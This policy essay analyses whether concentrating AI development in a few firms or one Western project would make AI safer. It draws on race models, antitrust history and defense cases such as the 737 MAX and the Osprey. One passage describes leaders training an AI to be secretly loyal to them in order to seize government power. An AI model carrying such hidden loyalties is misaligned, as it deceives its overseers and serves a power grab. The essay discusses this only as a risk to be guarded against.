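The Cairo Review expects the government to begin with reporting and testing, then demand a say over risky training runs and releases, and later bring some development into classified facilities. It would probably take over AI companies only after a crisis. According to the Review, the AI industry would increasingly resemble the defense industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in an emergency. China has less need to seize its AI companies, because it can already steer them through regulation,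 procurement and access to computing power.

American policy has moved some way in this direction. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day process for developers to give the government access to a model before release. It didn't require a license, but several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access anyway. Trump has also shown interest in the government taking stakes in the leading developers, and it already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. But it's too early to call this a settled plan. In the Fable 5 case, intelligence agencies, the White House and a cloud company seem to have improvised, and it's still unclear who has the authority to delay a model.

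### An F-35 program for AI

Belfield proposes a more deliberate arrangement in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would develop frontier AI together. The proposal is modeled on Lockheed Martin's F-35 program, which uses companies in several allied countries as subcontractors. Countries that contribute more get more technology, better chances to bid for work and earlier access to the aircraft. Belfield gives the program's initial research cost as $400 billion, but that figure is closer to the usual estimate for developing and buying the whole fleet.

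The partners would first agree to buy the next generation of AI chips before it was available. They would use the chips to train one frontier model, with thorough risk assessments and tests, and build larger clusters if this pilot went well. The remaining private and national projects could then join. At that stage, chipmakers might sell their best chips preferentially, or even exclusively, to the partnership. The American bloc could end up with a single frontier developer, matching the smallest number of suppliers that Perry's chart showed for any kind of weapon.

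Belfield compares the partnership with private companies and with a purely American project. Based on judgment rather than measurement, Belfield ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding conflict with rivals, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. The partnership is expected to be safer partly because a clear lead would give it more time for testing, and because its leaders would have to produce evidence for allied governments and companies, which would make a reckless decision by one person less likely.

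The second argument depends on how much power the allies would have. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions while the other partners are free to object or leave. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could replace it. Those three therefore can't easily threaten to leave over a skipped safety test.

In 2024, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. That level would probably stop criminal gangs but not the most capable states. Protection against those states could require background checks, travel restrictions and work in windowless rooms. Belfield warns that such secrecy can prevent people from checking one another's facts, as happened when the United States wrongly feared it had fewer bombers than the Soviet Union.

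### What could keep AI companies independent?

Open-weight models are the most obvious obstacle to a bloc that wants to control AI. A government can stop a company from selling access to a model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Controls on American companies may also drive customers away. The Cairo Review argues that each new intervention makes open models more attractive, particularly Chinese ones, because Washington has less power to interrupt access to them.

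If countries switch from American services to Chinese open models, the American bloc could weaken without the world becoming less divided. Those countries would still rely on Chinese developers for new versions, though they could keep using and modifying the old ones whatever Beijing decides. Militaries can also use open models, as Meta's arrangement with defense contractors shows.

New companies are still entering the AI industry, too, including xAI and DeepSeek, which both started in 2023. Each had a rich backer, so they don't prove that entry is easy, but in the 1990s no comparable newcomers replaced the aircraft makers that disappeared. Even the defense industry now attracts more outside money. Bego cites an estimate that defense startups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for all of 2024.

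Public stock markets might reduce AI companies' need for state money. Anthropic filed publicly in October 2026 for what could be the largest initial public offering ever, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and PitchBook reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June. A company that can raise money from shareholders has less reason to accept a government's terms to pay for its next computing cluster.

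A stock market listing doesn't guarantee independence, though, since Lockheed Martin and the other large defense contractors are all public companies. Anthropic's ownership structure might offer somewhat more protection. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. This structure makes it harder for outside investors to force the company to pursue military contracts, but it would not have prevented the restriction on Fable 5.

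### Would antitrust law stop AI mergers?

American antitrust officials have often made allowances for national security, though less often since the 1970s. O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* examines eleven episodes from 1916 onward. In seven of them, security and competition goals conflicted. Security generally prevailed in the four conflicts that began between 1943 and 1972, but in only one of the three since then. O'Keefe was working at OpenAI, which has an interest in the subject, when he wrote the paper.

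The most extreme case came in the Second World War, when President Roosevelt suspended most antitrust enforcement from March 1942 to June 1945. The War and Navy departments had complained that investigations were interfering with production. Thurman Arnold, the government's antitrust chief, still tried to prosecute railroads for fixing prices, but the government dropped the case and he resigned. In the 1950s, President Truman reduced a criminal case against the big oil companies to a civil one because he wanted their help during a crisis in Iran. The Eisenhower administration then gave them immunity to produce Iranian oil together.

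In 1981, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted the government to drop its antitrust suit against the telephone company AT&T because the military relied on AT&T's network. President Reagan let the suit continue, and AT&T was broken up. In 1984, Reagan stopped an airline investigation that had upset the British government. Presidents were involved in five of the seven conflicts, so the outcome of a dispute over AI may depend heavily on who is president.

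O'Keefe found only one case in which the US government got tougher on a company for security reasons unrelated to antitrust. In 1954 it revived a suit against the United Fruit Company, partly to show Latin American governments that the US government didn't serve the company's interests. Leniency was much more common. The historical record therefore suggests that an AI company that matters to national security has more reason to hope for favors than to fear a politically motivated antitrust suit.

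Defense companies did not get a general exemption from antitrust review in the 1990s. Some argued that review was unnecessary because the Pentagon, as the only buyer, could protect itself against high prices. Regulators and courts rejected this argument, and a Pentagon advisory board agreed with them in 1994. The board also found that no court had allowed an otherwise illegal defense merger on national security grounds.

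Security concerns can also weigh against larger companies. After Lockheed Martin bought the helicopter maker Sikorsky in 2015, the Pentagon sought its own power to block mergers, but dropped the idea when the antitrust agencies objected. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, argued in 2026 that competition can support national security by reducing dependence on single suppliers.

The trend toward economic reasoning may already be reversing. O'Keefe thought this could happen if security became as pressing as it was in the mid-twentieth century, and cited the mobile chip maker Qualcomm as an example. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission won an order against some of Qualcomm's business practices. The Justice Department sided with Qualcomm, arguing that the order would weaken the United States against China in 5G networks, and an appeals court suspended the order partly for security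 reasons. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* now advises technology companies to explain their antitrust positions in terms of national value.

Two American AI developers that wanted to merge would probably make the same argument about China. They might well succeed, especially with the president's support, but we can't estimate a reliable probability from eleven varied cases. Antitrust law wouldn't address much of the concentration in AI, because high costs can keep competitors out even without mergers.

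The Pentagon might have its own reason to oppose such a merger. It turned to OpenAI the same day Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. If the two companies had already merged, the Pentagon would have had one fewer alternative.

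## Would fewer developers race less?

If competition pushes AI developers to cut corners, having fewer developers should make AI safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an influential mathematical model of a race to build AI, mostly supports this idea. But it also implies that greater hostility between the remaining developers can cancel the benefit.

### The race model

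In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4 and loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5. The winner's AI then has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

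Enmity, e, measures how much a team dislikes a rival's victory. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

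s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. For instance, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. The second team would have to choose a safety level below 0.2 to win, but it already gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing.

### From five teams to two

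If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead among n teams is 1/(n + 1). Going from five teams to two doubles it from 1/6 to 1/3. If enmity stays at 0.5, safety at the average lead also doubles, from 1/3 to 2/3.

But the five teams could be companies in an open market, while the two could be the champions of rival blocs. If that difference doubles enmity to 1, safety at the average lead returns to 1/3.

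| Teams | Enmity | Average lead | Safety at the average lead | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 67.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 83.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 66.7% |

The last column comes from a formula in the paper that averages the risk over every possible lead. The result is almost the same. The risk barely changes if the number of teams falls from five to two while enmity doubles. Having fewer teams reduces the risk only if enmity rises more slowly than the average lead. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure capability or enmity on these scales.

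The model also assumes that each team dislikes all its rivals equally, which is a poor description of blocs. But the same reasoning works for unequal enmities, because the leader has to keep its safety at or below Δ/e for every rival. Suppose an American leader has a domestic competitor 0.1 behind it with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese competitor 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9. The leader could choose a safety of 0.5 if it faced only the domestic competitor, but the Chinese competitor limits it to 0.33. A merger of the two American companies would then raise safety only if it increased their lead over China. If the domestic competitor's enmity were 0.5 instead, the leader could choose only 0.2, and a merger would raise that to 0.33. So in this model, a merger within a bloc makes AI safer if the domestic rival limits the leader's safety more than the foreign one does.

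The effect also depends on which developers merge. If the leader buys the runner-up, it only has to worry about the third team. But if the second and third teams merge and pool their chips, the leader may face a stronger competitor than before.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The model assumes a single prize that goes entirely to the winner. AI companies currently share a market, and the company with the second-best AI system can still earn a lot of money. The assumption is more realistic if the first developer of some future system could gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that enmity can be high because the rivals already dislike each other or because the technology would greatly change the balance of power. They expect states to cut few corners on a new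 fighter jet, even against a bitter rival, because losing that race would do them little harm. If AI is a much bigger prize, the pressure to race may be greater than the defense record suggests.

Sharing the prize would reduce this pressure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts the race model to one way of doing this, in which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits.

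Another assumption is that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, the leader could choose a safety level of 2Δ/e, twice as high as before. Some precautions may make a product better, because customers want AI that does what they ask. One reader made a similar point in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model. Other precautions, such as delaying a release for months of testing, clearly slow developers down. Research that reduces how much speed developers lose to safety could therefore help as much as a longer lead.

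The model also has no government, and someone in the same discussion suggested adding a regulator. A national safety standard would limit the race between domestic developers without a merger, but not the race between blocs.

### Luck and secrecy

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues study a race between two states in which luck also plays a part, and a number called decisiveness determines how much a small advantage matters. By their formula, a state that is ahead by 0.1 after subtracting safety wins 52 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73 percent if it is 10, and over 99 percent if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win the race. When decisiveness is extremely high, the leader's best choice is again Δ/e.

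A race may become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American government was spending heavily to finish first. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against treating AI as a similarly certain race, partly because experts thought transformative AI was decades away, a forecast that now looks much too slow.

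Secrecy can make a race safer or more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, not even their own. If each team knows only its own capability, adding competitors can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With capabilities between 0 and 5 and an enmity of 0.5, their formula gives a 3 percent risk for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. When capability matters less, extra teams increase the risk in this case too.

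Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this kind of secrecy with full knowledge of a rival's capability. A state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, while one that learns it is close may drop almost all precautions. In their main example, full knowledge is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. AI developers have partial knowledge, since they can test each other's released models but have to guess about unreleased ones.

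The paper's main historical example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. On this account, better information might have prevented the buildup. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after learning it was ahead, so ignorance can explain only part of the race.

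Another extension lets the losing state also cause a disaster, for example through dangerous tests. Each state then controls only part of the total risk, so it has less reason to be careful, and the race becomes more dangerous. This version probably fits AI better than the original, since an AI model doesn't have to be the best in the world to do harm.

Related models disagree about whether a longer lead always lowers risk. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile state that has fallen behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk if enmity is low and raises it if enmity is high. A bloc that merges its companies to get further ahead might therefore make a desperate rival more reckless. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) analyzes a possible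 remedy, a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other knowledge in return.

### Do people behave this way?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people compete in pairs in a simple race. Each player repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

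The two main predictions failed. People whose maximum risk was 90 percent played about as unsafely as people whose maximum was 60 percent, and their attitudes to risk, tested separately, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants and found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. People also tended to play more safely when ahead, but this result only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another.

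This fits the idea that a comfortable lead allows more caution, but the evidence is modest. The patterns came from an exploratory analysis, and the setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk. Every race also had two players, so the experiment did not test whether fewer competitors would behave more safely.

### One Western project or several?

Some people want to combine all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at essentially any intellectual task, into a single project. This would be the most consolidation possible within the American bloc. Davidson and Hadshar's *Should there be just one western AGI project*, published by the research organization Forethought in December 2024, is still a useful analysis of the idea. It mainly concludes that nobody should be confident that a single project would be good. Davidson and Hadshar's best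 guess is that it would be bad, mostly because it would concentrate too much power.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. The gain might be small, because regulation could also restrain the companies. Competition can also improve safety, since companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, and try to sell products that customers trust.

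The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computers could increase the American lead and leave more time for testing, which was also part of Belfield's case for an allied partnership. But China might respond by combining its own projects, and a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic. Such a project might also be hard to pause at the critical moment if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China. In the race model, the project could increase both Δ and e.

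Davidson and Hadshar worry more about what the project's leaders could do with their power. No other Western developer would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. Its leaders might train an AI to be secretly loyal to them, which could help a small group seize control of the government. One remedy would be to let the project train and test the basic models while many companies adapted and sold them. But if that rule became inconvenient, a government could drop it more easily than it could remove a competitor.

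The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government help. It would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than several companies combined.

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several serious objections. One compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn of safe and dangerous AIs. If one dangerous AI could cause a catastrophe, we should draw as few times as possible. With a 5 percent risk per project, five independent projects would have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one dangerous AI. This argument doesn't depend on racing, so it would apply even if every company were equally careful.

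Davidson replied that a single careful company could also rescue the others, for instance by finding a way to make AI safe or by proving that standard training methods are dangerous. The critic doubted that companies would share valuable discoveries with competitors. Both arguments are weaker if the companies all use similar methods, because they would then tend to succeed or fail together. The main question is whether good safety work could spread before a dangerous system did irreversible harm. Davidson expected that it would for the next few years, but thought this could change once AI could design extremely destructive weapons.

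Another objection was that thieves only need to break into the least secure company. If a hacker has a 33 percent chance against each of three companies, the chance of at least one success is 70 percent. Hadshar answered that what matters is whether every company is secure enough, and expected that the US government could strongly protect two to five projects. That expectation is plausible but optimistic, given that no AI company had reached even the third of RAND's five security levels in 2024.

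John Wentworth, another commenter, thought the essay had missed the most important effect of centralization, that it would slow AI down a lot. Wentworth's example was fusion energy, where many small experiments gave way to a few huge ones and progress nearly stopped. Others replied that fusion was simply difficult and may have centralized for that reason. Slower progress would leave more time for safety research, so this could be an argument for a single project. A government could also stop one project more easily than several.

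Much of the disagreement depends on which danger people fear most. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many of their readers did. People who think it is much higher have more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for fewer risky projects. In a later reply in the thread, someone who appears to be one of the essay's authors prefers two projects to one, but also two to six, because of greater worry about racing. That seems reasonable, though it rests on judgment rather than evidence.

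The design of a single project may matter more than the decision to create one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes protected channels for employees who disagree with their managers and a board of technical experts with the legal power to block new training runs. Without such measures, a government could end up with a single developer that nobody has the power to stop.

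### Rivalry as an argument against rules

Rivalry between blocs can also weaken safety by leading governments to require less of it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor in China, argues that officials and companies use this belief to get rid of rules they dislike.

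American politicians and technology companies have often invoked foreign competition to oppose regulation. President Trump revoked the previous administration's AI order in January 2025, and the White House said that the order's requirements threatened American technological leadership. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without "European-style regulations." In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it did not become law. OpenAI and Google both cited global competition when they asked the federal government to limit state regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing show that he planned to use the argument against antitrust enforcement too, by warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

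Abiri sees a similar but weaker pattern in China. In 2023, Beijing dropped a plan to require licenses for all generative AI services before release, but kept strict content controls and mandatory security assessments. Abiri admits that the Chinese evidence is indirect, because the government's internal discussions are secret.

It is harder to show that rivalry caused the deregulation. Many of these politicians and companies would probably have opposed the rules anyway, and competition with China may just have been their most persuasive argument. But a company that a government sees as its champion against a rival bloc can use this argument more effectively than an ordinary company.

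The race model shows when the argument would be correct. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. If its government requires 0.6, the rival can win with a safety of just under 0.4, which is better for the rival than the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 it would get by losing. The risk of disaster is still about 60 percent, and the other bloc wins. But if safety slowed development only half as much, the leader would already choose 0.8, and the rule would not slow it down.

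Abiri disputes the assumption behind this reasoning that regulation slows companies down much, since clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Abiri also questions the assumption that a lead will last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country might permanently give up safety rules for an advantage of a few months. If leads are that short, winning is worth less and there is less reason to race. But a shrinking gap also makes Δ smaller, which increases the pressure to cut corners if the leaders still believe in a single decisive prize.

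Abiri also argues that deregulation makes a country less secure by removing protections against disinformation, biological weapons and AI that humans can't control. American officials seem to accept part of this. In 2026, the administration that had revoked the earlier AI order asked developers for early access to their models and restricted Fable 5 over weak safeguards. So rivalry has not removed all oversight, and fear of foreign or criminal misuse can even give security agencies a reason to intervene.

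## Were weapons and aircraft less safe when a few firms built them?

Nobody appears to have measured how the defense mergers of the 1990s affected accidents. Researchers have mostly studied money. Carril and Duggan looked at bidding, contract types and program costs, while *Defense Industry Consolidation and Weapon Systems Cost Growth*, by Stratogiannis and Zahos, covers cost overruns. Someone could use Carril and Duggan's method to check whether equipment failures rose most for the kinds of weapon whose makers had merged. But military aircraft stay in service for decades, so most of those flying in 2000 had designs older than the mergers, and a flaw introduced by a merged company might not cause a fatal accident for twenty years.

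We have only general accident data and a few well-documented cases. In these, industries with one or two main suppliers have had both very good and very bad safety records. Whether an independent authority can stop work seems to explain more of the difference than the number of firms does, although the evidence for this is limited.

### Military accident data

The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) is the broadest recent review. Congress created the commission after a series of fatal crashes that began in 2017. The commission counted 6,079 noncombat aviation accidents in fiscal years 2013 to 2018, which killed 198 people and destroyed 157 aircraft. The most serious category, Class A, covers accidents that cause a death, a permanent disability or at least $2 million in damage. The table gives the number of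 Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours.

| Service | 2007–2012 | 2013–2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | 2.43 | 3.30 | +36% |
| Navy | 1.15 | 1.34 | +17% |
| Air Force | 1.15 | 1.11 | −3% |
| Army | 1.77 | 1.19 | −33% |
| All services | 1.41 | 1.33 | −6% |

The overall rate fell slightly, but it rose by more than a third in the Marine Corps. The services fly different aircraft but buy them from much the same companies, so industry structure probably doesn't explain why their trends diverged. The commission blamed overwork, too few flight hours and maintenance shortcuts for the Marines' problems. It also worried that minor accidents, which can be an early sign of worse ones, had become about 20 percent more frequent across the military. In fiscal year 2019, the overall Class A rate rose to 1.82, higher than in any of the previous six years.

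These figures can't test the effect of the mergers, because they start in 2007, a decade after the last big one. The effect would be hard to detect even in a longer series. Historically, the services have attributed 80 percent of aviation accidents to mistakes by aircrews and mechanics. The other 20 percent includes design errors and malfunctions, but also bad weather and birds. If that proportion held for the 300 Class A accidents between 2013 and 2018, only 60 had these other causes. If worse engineering increased that number by a fifth, it would add 12 accidents in six years, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between two six-year periods about three times in ten.

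The records are also inconsistent. The services don't collect the same information about each accident, and an official at one military safety center told the commission that the system was unsuitable for data mining because people fill in the fields incorrectly.

The commission did find one problem in the industry's structure. When the Air Force set a retirement date for its A-10 attack aircraft, small and mid-size parts makers began switching to other work. The Air Force then postponed the retirement, but the suppliers had gone. When mechanics can't get a part, they often take one from another aircraft, or engineers approve the old part for longer use and the crew accepts the extra risk. The loss of suppliers may matter more for safety than the number of prime contractors, but the commission did not estimate how many accidents it caused.

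Civilian flying became more than twenty times safer as the number of airliner manufacturers fell. The commission cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found one death per 350,000 airline boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007, and one per 7.9 million more recently. Over the same decades, Lockheed stopped making airliners and Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas, so Boeing and Airbus came to build nearly all large passenger jets. Better engines, training, air traffic control and regulation presumably explain the improvement in safety, but if concentration did any harm, other improvements far outweighed it.

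### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known argument that a merger made aircraft less safe concerns the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. American antitrust officials had allowed Boeing to merge with McDonnell Douglas in 1997 partly because McDonnell Douglas by then had little chance of winning new airliner orders.

Boeing designed the MAX in a hurry to match a competitor. In December 2010, Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, and the next summer American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing decided to put bigger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. The new engines sat higher and farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers, so Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal part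 of the tail to push the nose back down.

The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and would do so again after the pilots corrected it. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail in each activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so that the system would work at lower speeds. The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training.

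On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including the software, a badly calibrated replacement sensor, and the crew's response.

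The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Selected Boeing employees, whom the company continues to pay, approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. The House transportation committee investigated the arrangement and reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

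The FAA also had a chance to act between the crashes. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on March 11, and the FAA followed two days later. U.S. airlines could not fly it again for 20 months.

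Many former employees blame the merger for this. They think McDonnell Douglas executives brought a focus on costs and share prices to Boeing, which engineers had run. Harry Stonecipher, who had led McDonnell Douglas and later became Boeing's chief executive, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing would be run like a business. In 2001, Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, far from the engineers who designed its airliners. From 2013 to 2019, it spent about $43 billion buying back its shares.

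But the case against blaming the merger is also fairly strong. Boeing launched the MAX 14 years after the merger, and the chief executive who approved the headquarters move had spent his career at the old Boeing. The company had serious safety problems before 1997 too. Rudder malfunctions brought down two 737s in 1991 and 1994, killing 157 people, and investigators took years to establish the cause. Boeing might have become more focused on its share price even without the merger, as many American companies did in those decades, but we can't observe what it would have done.

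Competition explains the specific decisions better than a lack of competition does. Boeing rushed because Airbus, its only major rival, was taking its customers, much as Uber's engineers had disabled an emergency brake with competitors in mind. But airlines couldn't punish Boeing much by switching, because Airbus had a waiting list of several years.

The FAA has since taken back some of the power it had delegated to Boeing. In November 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 a month, and raised the limit only in October 2025. So a regulator can restrain a manufacturer that its country can't easily replace, although the FAA did so only after 346 people had died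 in MAX crashes.

### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an airplane. Boeing and the helicopter maker Bell build it together, and no other company makes a military equivalent. The Marine Corps has 348 Ospreys, the Air Force 52 and the Navy 29. Four crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025).

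Two known mechanical problems played a part in the crashes that killed 13 of them. One is a clutch that can slip and then suddenly grip again, sending a surge of power through the aircraft. The program first observed this in 2010 and classified it as a serious risk, according to The Air Current's reporting on a Navy review. In June 2022, it happened in an Osprey over California, a shaft broke, and five Marines died. Rosenberg reported in the defense publication Janes that investigators found no fault with the crew or the maintenance. A redesigned part was still in component tests in December 2025.

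The other problem is flaws in the steel of the gears that drive the rotors. *Flawed metal & failed communication* (Head, 2024) describes this as a persistent manufacturing problem that also matters for other military and civilian aircraft. In November 2023, an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan after a gearbox failure, killing all eight people on board. Air Force investigators also faulted the decision to keep flying after repeated warnings of metal particles in the gearbox. But the crew was not in a good position to judge the danger. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, noted that the program office had not passed on the findings of earlier gearbox assessments.

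The Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages the Navy's aircraft, ordered a review of the Osprey in September 2023 and published it in December 2025. Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025) reports that the aircraft had 12 Class A accidents in four years. Seven involved part failures that the program had already identified as risks. The Osprey had 28 unresolved risks that could be catastrophic, more than any other Navy aircraft except the F-35. These risks had gone unresolved for more than ten years on average, compared with six for other naval aircraft, according to Newsday.

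The Osprey's accident rate rose in recent years. According to Moldafsky, Marine Corps Ospreys had 8.58 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal years 2015 to 2022 and 13.93 in the next two years. The Air Force's rate rose from 50.58 to 88.74, but it has few Ospreys, so a handful of accidents can change its rate a lot. Unlike the Class A rates above, these rates include less severe accidents. Investigators reported 242 causes, of which 73 were mechanical failures and 138 were human errors in operating or maintaining the aircraft. Many accidents involved both.

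The official findings place most of the responsibility on the government, although the case looks like an example of dependence on a single supplier. NAVAIR blamed the slow repairs on funding priorities, insufficient urgency and a lack of technical solutions. The three services also had different missions and tolerated different amounts of risk. GAO found that nobody was clearly responsible for making sure known risks were fixed. The services went five years without a joint conference about flying the aircraft and handling emergencies, and earlier reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had no way to track whether anyone carried out their recommendations.

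A second tiltrotor manufacturer might have helped by offering a better gearbox or another aircraft to buy, but it would not have settled who in the Pentagon had to pay for repairs. Having only one supplier may explain part of the delay, though neither review tried to measure how much.

Replacement of the Osprey's gearboxes is scheduled to finish in 2033 and of its clutch-related assemblies in 2034, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025). The Marine Corps intends to fly the aircraft through 2055, Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades* reports. NAVAIR says it is carrying out all 32 recommendations of its review and meeting regularly to check progress. But as of July 2026, GAO still listed all five of its own recommendations as open.

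### SUBSAFE

The Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, has a much better record with about as few suppliers. It began after USS Thresher, a new nuclear submarine, sank off New England during a test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 people on board. Investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and sprayed seawater onto electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines. During the overhaul before the dive, the shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14 percent of those substandard, but it left most of the rest untested.

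In December 1963, the Navy introduced certification rules that cover only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and allow it to surface in an emergency. For each of these parts, the builder must have measurements, test results or other records that someone else can check, showing that the design, material, construction and testing meet the requirements. The Navy won't let a submarine dive to its full depth without a certificate. If workers later open a certified system, even to replace a valve, they must document the work and show again that the system is sound.

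In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an accident researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes how the Navy divides power over these decisions. A program manager controls the budget and schedule. A separate technical authority sets the safety requirements, and only that authority can approve exceptions. The manager may choose the cheapest option, but only from those the technical authority accepts. A third office checks that everyone follows the rules. All three belong to the Navy, so the technical authority is independent of the project but not of the customer.

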